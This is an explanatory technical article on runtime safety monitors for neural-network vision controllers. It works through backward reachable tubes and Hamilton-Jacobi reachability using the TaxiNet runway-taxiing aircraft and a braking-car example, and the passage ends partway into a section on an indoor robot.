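# Runtime safety monitors based on reachability analysis for learned controllers

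## Learned controllers, perception errors and runtime monitors

A learned controller is a controller with at least one trained neural network. The network may estimate the vehicle's position from a camera image, turn such an estimate into a steering command, or do both. Some perception tasks, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, have no workable solution without neural networks, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. This is partly why engineers accept the networks in cars, drones and aircraft. But nobody can list in advance the images on which a network will go badly wrong.

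A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether the learned controller may keep control. When the monitor raises an alarm, a simpler or safer program, the fallback controller, takes over. Reachability analysis offers a principled way to decide when to raise the alarm. It computes the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the vehicle will reach an unsafe state if the learned controller stays in control.

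### The closed loop

The state x is the list of numbers that describe the system at an instant, such as position, heading and speed. A command u, for example a turning rate, changes how the state moves. The dynamics f express this as an equation for the rate of change of the state:

ẋ = f(x, u)

A camera-based controller receives an image I = S(x, d) rather than the state x itself. Here S is the sensor and d stands for conditions outside the vehicle that affect the image, such as the time of day or cloud cover. The controller π maps the image to a command, u = π(I). The command moves the vehicle, the camera takes its next image from the new state, and the cycle repeats. The closed loop is this cycle of sensor, perception, controller and physical motion, analysed together. The notation comes from *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty,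 Gupta and Bansal, 2024).

Putting the pieces together gives

ẋ = f(x, π(S(x, d)))

For fixed conditions d, the right-hand side depends only on the state, so the starting state determines every later state. This greatly simplifies the problem, because a state may have three numbers while an image has many thousands. Engineers can write down f, and they have the network inside π, but they have no formula for S, which gives the pixels that a camera will record at a given spot on a given runway. Chakraborty and colleagues instead query a photorealistic simulator, one state at a time. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a version of the loop in which the conditions may change at every step, so one state leads to a set of possible next states.

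### TaxiNet

Much of the research on camera-based controllers uses the same test case, an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. Boeing developed the original system, TaxiNet, for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), its network has 24 layers and uses a picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its angle to the centreline in degrees. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

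Academic groups mostly use a much smaller related network. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) shrinks each camera image to 8 × 16 grey pixels and trains a network with 32 hidden units. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives the steering law and the equations of motion that later papers adopted.

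In that version a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, simulated in the X-Plane flight simulator, taxis at a constant v = 5 m/s. A virtual camera on the right wing supplies the images. Three numbers make up the state: the cross-track error p_x, which is the sideways distance from the centreline; the downtrack position p_y, which is the distance along the runway; and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, give the dynamics as

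ṗ_x = v sin θ, ṗ_y = v cos θ, θ̇ = u

The earlier paper *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) has the sine and cosine the other way round. With θ measured from the centreline, the sine belongs in the first equation, because an aircraft pointing straight down the runway has no sideways motion.

The network reads the image and returns estimates p̂_x and θ̂, where the hats mark them as estimates. A fixed formula then turns them into a turning rate:

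u = tan(−0.74 p̂_x − 0.44 θ̂)

The expression in brackets is a steering angle, which turns the aircraft back the other way when it is off to one side or pointing to one side. The tangent comes from the geometry of a wheeled vehicle. Katz and colleagues give the turning rate as (v/L) tan φ, where φ is the steering angle and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels, so v/L is one per second and drops out of the formula. The coefficients are for distances in metres and angles in degrees. Akinwande and colleagues list the heading in radians, but that cannot be right, because at 10 m from the centreline the first term alone is −7.4, which is a gentle steering angle in degrees but more than a full turn in radians.

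The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. Here it holds every position off the runway. On runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, whose edges lie 10 m either side of the centreline, that means

O = {x : |p_x| ≥ 10}

The limits differ for other runways. Chakraborty and colleagues vary the conditions d by time of day (morning, evening or night) and sky (clear or overcast). In the equations, the downtrack position does not affect the aircraft's sideways motion or turning, but it matters a good deal in practice because the markings in view change as the aircraft moves along the runway.

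TaxiNet is a small problem by the standards of 2026, with a slow aircraft and a state of only three numbers. Researchers still use it because they can compute the full set of dangerous states and compare methods against that set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built from the TaxiNet controller.

### Why a perception error is not yet a failure

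The size of the errors in p̂_x and θ̂ is a poor basis for judging TaxiNet, because errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a vision error may not matter to a stationary robot but may be catastrophic for a high-speed drone. The consequences also depend on where the vehicle is. In Chakraborty and Bansal's example, the same prediction error is more dangerous to a fast drone near a wall than in an empty hallway.

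Suppose, in the taxiing equations, that the network's cross-track estimate is always 4 m too low and its heading estimate is perfect. An aircraft that starts on the centreline drifts sideways and settles 4 m off it, where the estimate equals zero. This breaks Boeing's 1.5 m requirement, but the aircraft is still 6 m from the runway edge. If the aircraft instead starts at p_x = 9 m with its nose 15 degrees outward, then under a perfect estimate it swings out to about 9.9 m and comes back. Under the 4 m error it steers back too gently and crosses the runway edge at 10 m after about 1.2 seconds. The same perception error therefore causes a system failure only in the second case.

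Both kinds of mismatch occur with the real network. Chakraborty and colleagues found states where TaxiNet's estimate was far off but the aircraft completed its run, apparently because the steering law compensated for the error. They also found states where the initial error was small and the aircraft left the runway. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the estimation error exceeds a threshold would stop the aircraft needlessly in the first group and miss the second. Changing the threshold does not fix this, because lowering it to catch the small errors that lead to runway departures also flags more harmless ones.

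Perception errors can still cause failures. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) repeated the runs in which Boeing's system had failed, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading. Every run then met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all of those failures. The researchers could establish this only by running the whole loop. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that, for newer and larger models too, a strong benchmark score for one component does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly or fails safely.

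### What testing and proof leave undone

One way to look for failures of the whole loop is to run it many times before deployment. Fremont and colleagues did this in over 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, with random weather, time of day and starting position. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 m of it in ten seconds and stay there. Only 55.2% of runs passed, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. The best of the networks retrained on a broader set of images left the runway in 0.6% of runs, but it still could not handle a stretch where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

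Testing of this kind is worth doing, but it is a weak basis for promising safety. Four thousand half-minute runs amount to about 33 hours of taxiing, whereas commercial aviation requires protection against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Random search can also miss rare failures. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 simulations to find one instance of a TaxiNet failure that occurs only from a few precise starting positions.

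A mathematical proof can cover every starting state in a region at once, including states that no test tried. Researchers have workable methods for controllers that receive the exact state, but Akinwande and colleagues described the problem in September 2026 as "largely open" for camera-based controllers. A proof for a camera-based controller needs a mathematical model of the camera, and its guarantee applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the model is accurate. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that their controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states, but the proof covers only images that their image generator can produce, and they trained that generator on a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The proof may not cover images that show a new skid mark or an unusual shadow.

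Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the networks themselves. Developers train them from examples, so they have no written specification of where they should work. Their inputs are too varied to check exhaustively, and their inner workings are hard to trace. They can also return a wrong answer with high confidence, so their confidence scores are a poor warning of errors. Some risk therefore remains when the system enters service and has to be managed while the system runs.

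### Monitors and fallback controllers

Monitors and fallbacks are also used with controllers other than neural networks. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues use this incident to introduce what they call run time assurance. The primary controller was the pilot, and the rescue did not depend on any model of how he flew. Engineers can use the same arrangement with a neural network and later replace the network without proving the safety mechanism again from scratch.

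In the simplest form the monitor acts as a switch:

u = π(I) while the monitor is silent; u = π_fallback once it raises an alarm

The fallback may perform the task less well than the learned controller, as long as it is safer. Gupta and colleagues give as examples a slower but more careful navigation program, a human operator and a complete stop. For TaxiNet, Chakraborty and colleagues try two fallbacks. One keeps the steering law but replaces the camera estimate with a noisy position and heading that satellite navigation could supply. The other reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each image the monitor flags, until the aircraft stops if necessary.

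Stopping the aircraft at every doubt would be safe but useless. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides on a taxiing system of this type, lists two aims: keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and minimise unnecessary stops. The slides also include the question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network they guard. The taxiing results were encouraging, as Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the demonstration system stayed safe even with defects in its learned component. Hobbs and colleagues still warn against treating a monitor as a substitute for confidence in the primary controller.

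Traditional safety monitors compare the vehicle's state with a limit and, as Ferreira and colleagues observe, often rely on the state estimate being correct. This is a problem for camera-based systems such as TaxiNet, where the estimate itself may be wrong. The designer can add an independent sensor or build a failure detector, which classifies each camera image as leading to failure or not. The detector is usually another neural network, with errors of its own.

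The monitor also needs a rule for when to act, and it must act before the vehicle reaches the failure set. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The aircraft in the worked example is in a similar position 9 m from the centreline. It is still on the runway, but under its faulty estimate it is already heading off, and it would need a correct estimate within about half a second to stay on. The designer must therefore work backwards from the failure set to the states that lead into it, so that the alarm sounds while the fallback can still change the outcome.

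## How backward reachable tubes separate safe from unsafe states

Reachability analysis traces a system's paths either forwards or backwards in time. The forward reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given later time if it starts in a given region. The backward reachable set contains every state from which the system will be in a chosen target set at a given later time. In safety work, the target is the failure set O. For the taxiing aircraft, the ten-second backward reachable set contains the states from which the aircraft will be off the runway exactly ten seconds later.

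The word "exactly" causes trouble. An aircraft that runs onto the grass after four seconds and is back on the tarmac after eight does not belong to that set, although it has plainly failed. The backward reachable tube does include it, because the tube contains all states from which the system enters the failure set at any moment up to the horizon. Let ξ(τ) be the state at time τ on the path that starts from x at time t, and let the horizon run from t to T. For a system under one fixed controller,

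backward reachable set = {x : ξ(T) ∈ O}

backward reachable tube = {x : ξ(τ) ∈ O for some τ in [t, T]}

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) uses the term "backward reachable set" for what *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) and most later papers call the "backward reachable tube".

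Under a fixed controller, forward and backward analysis in principle classify the same states as safe. Backward analysis suits a monitor better because the designer can compute the tube before operation, and the monitor then only has to look up the current state. It can also reject fewer safe states in practice. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that passes an obstacle on one side or the other depending on where it starts. A forward method that encloses all possible futures in a single convex shape has to cover both routes, so it also covers the obstacle and cannot certify the robot as safe. Working back from the obstacle avoids this problem because none of the starting states lead into the obstacle.

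### The value function

Membership in the tube is a yes-or-no matter, which is awkward to compute with. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces it with a number. The first ingredient is the signed distance l(x) from a state to the failure set, which is positive outside the failure set, zero on its boundary and negative inside. For the taxiing aircraft,

l(x) = 10 − |p_x|

Any reasonably smooth function that is zero or less on the failure set and positive everywhere else would work. Signed distance is convenient because the result is in metres.

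The value function V is the smallest signed distance along the future path:

V(x, t) = min over τ in [t, T] of l(ξ(τ))

If V is zero or less, the path touches the failure set at some moment within the horizon, so the tube is

{x : V(x, t) ≤ 0}

The earlier example of the aircraft 9 m from the centreline, with its nose pointing outward, shows how l and V differ. Its signed distance l is 1 m regardless of the network's estimates, but V is about 0.1 m with perfect estimates and negative with the 4 m error. A monitor that used only the current distance would treat the two cases alike.

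### Deriving the equation

Computing V from its definition would mean simulating a path from every state. Dynamic programming avoids this by splitting each path into a short first step and everything after it. Over a step of length δ, the smallest future distance is either the distance now or the smallest distance from the next moment onwards, whichever is less:

V(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), V(x + fδ, t + δ) }

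Here f is short for the closed-loop velocity f(x, π(S(x, d))), with the outside conditions d fixed. For a small step, the value at the next moment is the present value plus its rate of change along the path times δ:

V(x + fδ, t + δ) ≈ V(x, t) + δ(D_t V + ∇V·f)

The term D_t V is the rate at which V changes with the clock when the state stays put. The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V changes in each direction of the state space, and ∇V·f combines those slopes with the system's velocity to give the change that comes from moving. Putting the second line into the first and subtracting V(x, t) from both sides leaves

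0 ≈ min{ l(x) − V, δ(D_t V + ∇V·f) }

The smaller of two numbers is zero when one of them is zero and the other is not negative. Dividing one of them by a positive δ does not change that, so as δ shrinks to nothing the equation becomes

min{ D_t V + ∇V·f, l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x)

Chakraborty and colleagues use this form for TaxiNet. If the system has yet to reach its closest approach to the failure set, l(x) is larger than V, so the first term must be zero and V stays constant along the system's path. If the system is at its closest approach now, V equals l(x) and may rise once that point has passed. At time T, V equals l(x) because the horizon ends there and the smallest future distance is the present one. A solver starts from this known end value and works backwards in time, usually on a grid of states.

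V often has kinks where the gradient does not exist, for example where the left and right runway edges are equally near. Mathematicians handle these kinks with a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the viscosity solution of their version of the equation is continuous and that the states where it is zero or less make up the tube. One of their earlier formulations was hard to solve numerically, and another was unsound for some non-convex problems.

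The 2005 version looks slightly different. For a fixed controller it reads

D_t V + min{0, ∇V·f} = 0

and it has the same solution as long as neither the dynamics nor the failure set changes with time. UW CTRL's *HJ reachability*, a set of university course notes, explains the zero as a way of freezing V whenever the system is moving towards higher values, so that the lowest value stays on record. The proof by Mitchell and colleagues uses a similar device. They let an imaginary opponent stop the clock once the system is inside the failure set, which prevents the system from passing straight through and escaping before time runs out.

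### A braking car

A car driving at a wall is simple enough to solve by hand. Its state consists of the distance z to the wall and the speed v. While the car brakes at a constant rate a,

ż = −v, v̇ = −a

The failure set is z ≤ 0, and the signed distance is l = z. The car needs v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres to stop, so with a long enough horizon

V = z − v²/(2a)

This V satisfies the equation. Its gradient is (1, −v/a) and the state changes at rate f = (−v, −a), so ∇V·f = −v + v = 0. V does not depend on time, so D_t V is also zero, and l − V = v²/(2a) is positive while the car is moving.

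Suppose that the car is travelling at 10 m/s, that the learned controller brakes at 4 m/s² and that the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², the most the car can do. The learned controller needs 12.5 m to stop and the fallback needs 10 m, and these distances are where the two tubes end at this speed. At 11 m from the wall,

V = 11 − 12.5 = −1.5 m under the learned controller

V = 11 − 10 = +1 m under the fallback

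The fallback stops the car a metre short of the wall. The −1.5 m means that the car would stop 1.5 m past the wall if nothing were in the way; the real car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. Between 10 m and 12.5 m, the learned controller crashes and the fallback does not, so a monitor that switches to the fallback in this band prevents the crash, provided that its distance and speed measurements are exact. The band widens quickly with speed. At 20 m/s, the learned controller's tube ends at 50 m and the fallback's at 40 m.

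### Choosing the horizon

A horizon that is too short makes dangerous states look safe. If only s seconds remain, and the car needs longer than that to stop, the value becomes

V = z − vs + as²/2

With a horizon of 1 s, the car at 10 m/s under the learned controller travels 10 − 2 = 8 m. If it starts 11 m from the wall, V is therefore +3 m, and the monitor classifies the state as safe. But the car hits the wall after about 1.63 s, beyond the horizon.

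Repeating the one-second check continuously does not prevent the crash. The alarm then sounds one second before impact, when the car is 5.46 m from the wall and moving at 7.46 m/s. The fallback needs 5.57 m to stop from that speed, so the car still hits the wall, though only at about 1 m/s. For the alarm to be useful, the look-ahead time has to cover the whole failure, including the time the fallback needs.

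Lengthening the horizon never shrinks the tube, since a path that fails within one second also fails within two. For the car at 10 m/s under the learned controller, the tube stops growing at 2.5 s, when the car has either stopped or crashed. Other systems have no such cutoff. Chakraborty and colleagues use 10 s for the taxiing aircraft, which covers 50 m of runway in that time at 5 m/s, so a state from which the aircraft would drift off the runway after 12 s counts as safe. With an unlimited horizon and the best possible control, the states outside the tube form the largest set in which the system can be kept safe forever, according to *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023).

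### Fixed controller, best control and worst-case disturbance

Papers use the name "backward reachable tube" for several different sets, and confusing them can lead to wrong conclusions about safety.

The tube defined above is the fixed-controller tube, which contains the states from which a particular controller, such as TaxiNet, takes the system into the failure set.

The best-control tube contains the states from which no control within the vehicle's physical limits can prevent failure. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, call it the minimal tube, because the control keeps it as small as possible. In the braking example, if the car cannot steer around the wall, this tube ends at 10 m because the fallback already brakes as hard as the car can.

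A worst-case disturbance tube contains the states from which at least one disturbance within stated limits causes a failure. A disturbance is an influence that the designer cannot choose, such as wind, a slope or a slippery road. The designer can combine the tube with either a fixed controller or the best control. In air traffic work, the disturbance can be the steering of another aircraft. In an example that Mitchell and colleagues describe, the failure set is any position within five miles of the other aircraft, and the tube extends many miles in front of an aircraft but not much behind it, because aircraft always move forward.

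Suppose a wet road can weaken the car's braking by up to 0.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the tubes then end at these distances from the wall:

| | Dry road | Wet road, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 12.5 m | 14.3 m |
| Best possible control | 10 m | 11.1 m |

At 11 m on a wet road, even the best control may fail.

The best-control tube always lies inside the fixed-controller tube for the same disturbances, because if every control fails from a state, so does this controller. Adding disturbances enlarges either tube or leaves it unchanged, provided that zero disturbance is still possible. The best-control tube with disturbances can be smaller or larger than the fixed-controller tube without them. In the table it is smaller (11.1 m against 12.5 m), but it would reach 14.3 m if the road could weaken braking by 1.5 m/s².

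The equation changes in one place. With u for the control and w for the disturbance, the best-control tube comes from

min{ D_t V + max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w), l(x) − V } = 0

The control pushes V up and the disturbance pushes it down. The disturbance goes second, so it can respond to the control's present choice but not to its future ones. Bansal and colleagues point out that wind does not really react to a pilot. The assumption accounts for the one gust, among all possible gusts, that happens to be the worst for the chosen control. Mitchell and colleagues give the disturbance this advantage so that the computed tube is not too small. They acknowledge that the calculation also lets an unknown constant, such as the vehicle's mass, change from moment to moment, which may make the tube much too pessimistic.

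Letting the control vary also makes the exact-time sets less useful. Under a fixed controller, the tube is the union of all the exact-time sets up to the horizon. This does not hold for the best-control tube, as Mitchell showed in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*. For example, a car can vary its speed between 5 and 15 m/s but cannot stop or swerve, and a metre-wide strip of ice crosses the road 20 m ahead. For any given instant, the driver can choose a speed that keeps the car off the ice at that instant, so none of the exact-time sets contains the car's present state. Yet every choice of speed takes the car over the ice within about four seconds. Mitchell concludes that, of the forward and backward sets and tubes he compares, only the backward tube always correctly shows whether a safe control exists.

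Some papers on camera-based controllers blur the difference between the fixed-controller and best-control tubes. Chakraborty and colleagues define their tube for one fixed controller but describe it as the states from which failure is "unavoidable", and Chakraborty and Bansal similarly write that entry "cannot be avoided". Both statements are true only while the analysed controller remains in use. In the braking example, failure from the state at 11 m would count as unavoidable by this wording, although the fallback stops the car with a metre to spare. Switching to a fallback inside the tube can help only because failure is still avoidable from some of its states.

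Chakraborty and Bansal also compare TaxiNet's tube with the tube of an ideal version whose network always reports the true position and heading. They found, as they expected, that the ideal tube lies inside the actual one. The comparison is a useful measure of how much harm the network's errors do, but no theorem guarantees that the ideal tube will lie inside the actual one. The ideal version is another fixed controller with the same steering law, so it need not be the best possible controller. If the network overestimates the distance from the centreline, the aircraft turns back more sharply, and it could recover from a state near the edge where it would not with perfect estimates.

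The 2005 theorem linking V to the tube omitted a condition that is needed when disturbances are present: for each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show this in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* with a counterexample in which a point moves steadily towards a tiny obstacle. The controller can push the point sideways with any strength up to a limit, while the disturbance must push at full strength to one side or the other. The equation gives V = 0, which under the old theorem means that collision is certain. But the controller can wait until the disturbance has pushed the point slightly off course and then push the same way at full strength. The disturbance can cancel that push but cannot undo the drift, so the point misses the obstacle. The problem affects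 only states where V is exactly zero, and the paper says practitioners need not worry about it. It cannot arise for a fixed controller without disturbances, because each state then has only one velocity.

### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

Staying out of the failure set is rarely the whole task, because a parked aircraft is safe but gets nowhere. The reach-avoid tube contains the states from which the system reaches a goal within the horizon without entering the failure set first. Let r(x) be positive inside the goal and negative outside it. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, score a path in this way:

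R(x, t) = max over s in [t, T] of min{ r(ξ(s)), min over τ in [t, s] of l(ξ(τ)) }

For each possible arrival time s, the formula takes the smaller of two numbers, how far inside the goal the system is at time s and its smallest distance from the failure set before then. R is the largest of these values over all arrival times, and the system succeeds if R is positive.

Suppose the last 2 m before the wall are a parking bay, and the fallback is braking from 10 m/s. From 13 m away, the car stops 3 m from the wall, so it is safe but misses the bay. From 11 m, it stops in the bay. From 9 m, it enters the bay and then hits the wall, but this still counts as a success under the formula because the failure set no longer matters once the car has reached the goal. A designer who wants the car to stop in the bay must therefore include a low speed in the definition of the goal.

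Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, derived equations for this problem and for the variant in which the system must be in the goal at the final moment. They applied the equations to two aircraft that had to pass through assigned windows of space and time, in wind, without coming too close to each other. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) extended the method to goals and obstacles that move. The 2026 paper by Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues adds a combined task, in which the system must avoid failure until it either reaches the goal in time or ends in an acceptable state. For a taxiing aircraft, this could mean reaching the gate or at least still being on the taxiway when the horizon ends.

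### Outer and inner approximations

Outside textbook cases such as the braking car, nobody can compute these tubes exactly, so the direction of the error matters. For a tube of unsafe states, the designer needs an outer approximation, a computed set that contains the whole true tube. If the computed boundary for the learned controller is at 13 m instead of 12.5 m, the monitor raises a needless alarm at 12.7 m but misses no crash. An inner approximation, which lies inside the true tube, might end at 12 m. The monitor would then raise no alarm at 12.2 m, and the car would hit the wall. Rober and colleagues rule out inner approximations as safety guarantees for this reason.

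For goals, the approximation must instead be an inner one. Under the fallback, the car at 10 m/s stops in the parking bay if it starts braking between 10 m and 12 m from the wall. An outer approximation of that range might extend to 12.4 m, but a car that started braking at 12.3 m would stop short of the bay. An inner approximation from 10.3 m to 11.7 m leaves out some good starting points, but the car will stop in the bay from every point it includes.

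Disturbances also require treating unsafe sets and goals differently. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) define predecessors, the earlier states that lead to a given set, in two ways. For unsafe sets they include every state that may lead there under some disturbance, and for goals they include only the states that must lead there under all disturbances. For linear systems, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) likewise provides an outer approximation of the best-control tube for unsafe targets and an inner approximation of the corresponding tube for goals.

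Using the wrong tube has the same effect as approximating on the wrong side. The best-control tube is an inner approximation of the learned controller's tube, so a designer who treated it as the full set of states where the learned controller fails would miss those between 10 m and 12.5 m. By contrast, the set of states from which at least one possible control leads to failure contains the tube of any controller the vehicle could have. Rober and colleagues call this set "very conservative" because it includes states from which only deliberately bad driving would cause a crash.

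When the Hamilton-Jacobi equation is solved numerically on a grid, the computed boundary of the tube can be very close to the true one and still leave some unsafe states outside. Mitchell and colleagues noted in 2005 that viability theory, a related approach, provided guaranteed outer and inner approximations, but that these were not yet available for numerical solutions of their own equation.

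## Computing the tube on a grid with a camera simulator

Solving the value equation requires the closed-loop velocity f(x, π(S(x, d))), which has no formula when the sensor S is a camera. Searching the space of images directly for dangerous ones is also impractical. The simulator's camera image for TaxiNet has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers in total, and most combinations of these numbers are noise that no camera would record.

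Chakraborty and Bansal noticed that a grid-based solver uses the velocity only at finitely many grid points, so it does not need the formula. A photorealistic simulator can supply the image at each point.

### From images to a tube

The first step is to choose a region of states and lay a grid over it. For TaxiNet, the region runs from −11 to 11 m in cross-track error, from 100 to 250 m along the runway and from −28 to 28 degrees in heading. The grid has 101 values of each variable, which gives 101³ = 1,030,301 points. Neighbouring points are 0.22 m apart in cross-track error, 1.5 m along the runway and 0.56 degrees in heading.

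Next, the simulator places the aircraft at each grid point x_i and renders one image. The program runs TaxiNet on the image and stores the resulting turning rate:

û_i = π(S(x_i, d))

The aircraft does not drive anywhere during this step. Once the table of turning rates is complete, the solver no longer needs the camera or the network.

The solver then works backwards from the end of the horizon, where V equals the signed distance l. In its simplest form, one backward step of length δ is

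V_i(t) = min{ l(x_i), V_i(t + δ) + δ ∇V_i(t + δ)·f(x_i, û_i) }

This is the dynamic programming rule behind the value equation, applied at a single grid point. The solver estimates the gradient ∇V_i from the differences between V at this point and at its neighbours. Chakraborty and Bansal used Mitchell's Level Set Toolbox, a MATLAB package that does the same with more accurate gradient formulas.

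At the grid point 9.02 m from the centreline with the nose 14 degrees outward, the signed distance is 0.98 m and the aircraft is moving sideways at 5 sin 14° = 1.21 m/s. After one backward step of 0.01 s, V is 0.98 − 0.012 = 0.968 m. The stored turning rate doesn't affect this first step, because l does not depend on heading. After it, V does depend on heading, because an aircraft pointing further outward loses more distance. From the second step on, a turn back towards the centreline therefore raises V. A ten-second horizon takes 1,000 steps, all using the same table of turning rates.

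Finally, the designer reads off the tube, which consists of the points with V ≤ 0, and collects the images that the simulator rendered there:

{ S(x_i, d) : V_i ≤ 0 }

An image in this collection is not necessarily misleading, because from some states close to the runway edge the aircraft leaves the runway even with perfect estimates. To find the cause of a failure, Chakraborty and Bansal picked a state in the tube, simulated the full run from there and looked at the images along the way. They did this part by hand.

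### Checking the time saved

The TaxiNet analysis took about 6.5 hours, including the search for failure cases. Rendering images and running the network took most of that time. The total averages about 0.023 s per grid point.

Chakraborty and Bansal compare the grid method with simulating a full trajectory from each grid point, which they estimate would take 67.5 days at an average of 6 s per trajectory. They also report that sampling the states adequately took about 10⁵ data points, but 10⁵ trajectories at 6 s each would take only about 7 days. The 67.5-day estimate corresponds to about 972,000 trajectories, which is close to the number of grid points, so the 10⁵ is almost certainly a mistake for 10⁶. A later paper by Chakraborty and colleagues gives consistent figures of 10⁶ trajectories, 6 s each and about 70 days. With the corrected count, the grid method is about 250 times faster than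 simulating the trajectories, rather than the 26 times or so that 10⁵ would imply.

The grid method does save time, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Trajectory simulation is slow because it renders a new image and runs the network again at every time step of every run. Chakraborty and Bansal credit dynamic programming with removing these repeated queries, but their removal is mostly due to the table of stored controls. With the same table, a designer could also simulate a million trajectories, interpolating between grid points, without rendering another image. Simulating from every grid point is also wasteful, because when one run leaves the runway, every earlier state in that run also belongs to the tube.

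### Failures of the taxiing aircraft

The tube computed with TaxiNet's real estimates extends beyond the tube for perfect estimates mainly near the left and right edges of the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal mapped the network's estimation error over the same states and found unusually high error where the aircraft is close to an edge and points away from the centreline. In those states the camera image shows only a small part of the runway.

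The tube is symmetric about the centreline with perfect estimates, but larger on the right with the real network. The camera is on the right wing, so it captures more of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline, and the network locates the aircraft better there. An engineer could have guessed this asymmetry from the camera's position, but the tube also gives its size in metres and degrees.

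A less predictable failure appeared 110 m along the runway, where the tube was oddly large for aircraft starting on the right and pointing towards the edge. In a simulated run from one of these states, the network misidentified a marking at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. To test this explanation, Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking in the images with a runway-coloured patch. The aircraft then completed its run from the same starting state.

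They also computed the tube for 9 p.m., expecting worse results in the dark. At 110 m, the night tube was smaller than the morning one in the region of the marking failure, because the marking was too dim to mislead the network. To test this explanation, they again edited the image, gradually blending the bright morning marking into the night image from one state without changing the rest of the image. The error in the estimated cross-track position fell as the marking became dimmer, which is good evidence that the marking was responsible, rather than some other difference between morning and night.

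Darkness helped in some places, but at 190 m the night tube was larger than the morning tube near the left edge. From one state there, the aircraft completed its run in the morning but left the runway at night, when the network could not detect the centreline. A rule such as "use the camera only in daylight" would therefore remove some failures and add others.

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues again found the marking failure and the night failures, using a tube that a neural network had learned. They also found little difference between clear and overcast skies. TaxiNet averages each camera image down to a much coarser one before using it, and the coarse images look much the same under both skies.

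Random testing finds a single example of the marking failure faster, on average, than computing the tube on the grid. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to hit the failure once, which at 6 s each takes under 15 minutes, compared with 6.5 hours for the grid. The tube's advantage is that it shows the whole region of starting states from which the failure happens. A random tester has only one failed run, often among many others with different causes, and has to work out that it is a new kind of failure.

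Testers can trace failures to a cause if they do enough runs and investigate the results. When Fremont and colleagues plotted their random runs of Boeing's network against the time of day, they noticed erratic results on clear afternoons. They suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results disappeared. The smaller academic network doesn't seem to have this weakness, since Chakraborty and colleagues saw little effect from the shadow in the evening. A list of failures therefore applies to only one trained network, and a designer who retrains the network has to run it on all the images again.

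### An indoor robot with five state variables

The second test of the method was a wheeled robot that crosses an office to a goal using a single colour camera. Its state has five numbers: two for position, the heading θ, the forward speed v and the turning speed ω. The controls are the two accelerations a and α:

ṗ_x = v cos θ, ṗ_y = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω, v̇ = a, ω̇ = α

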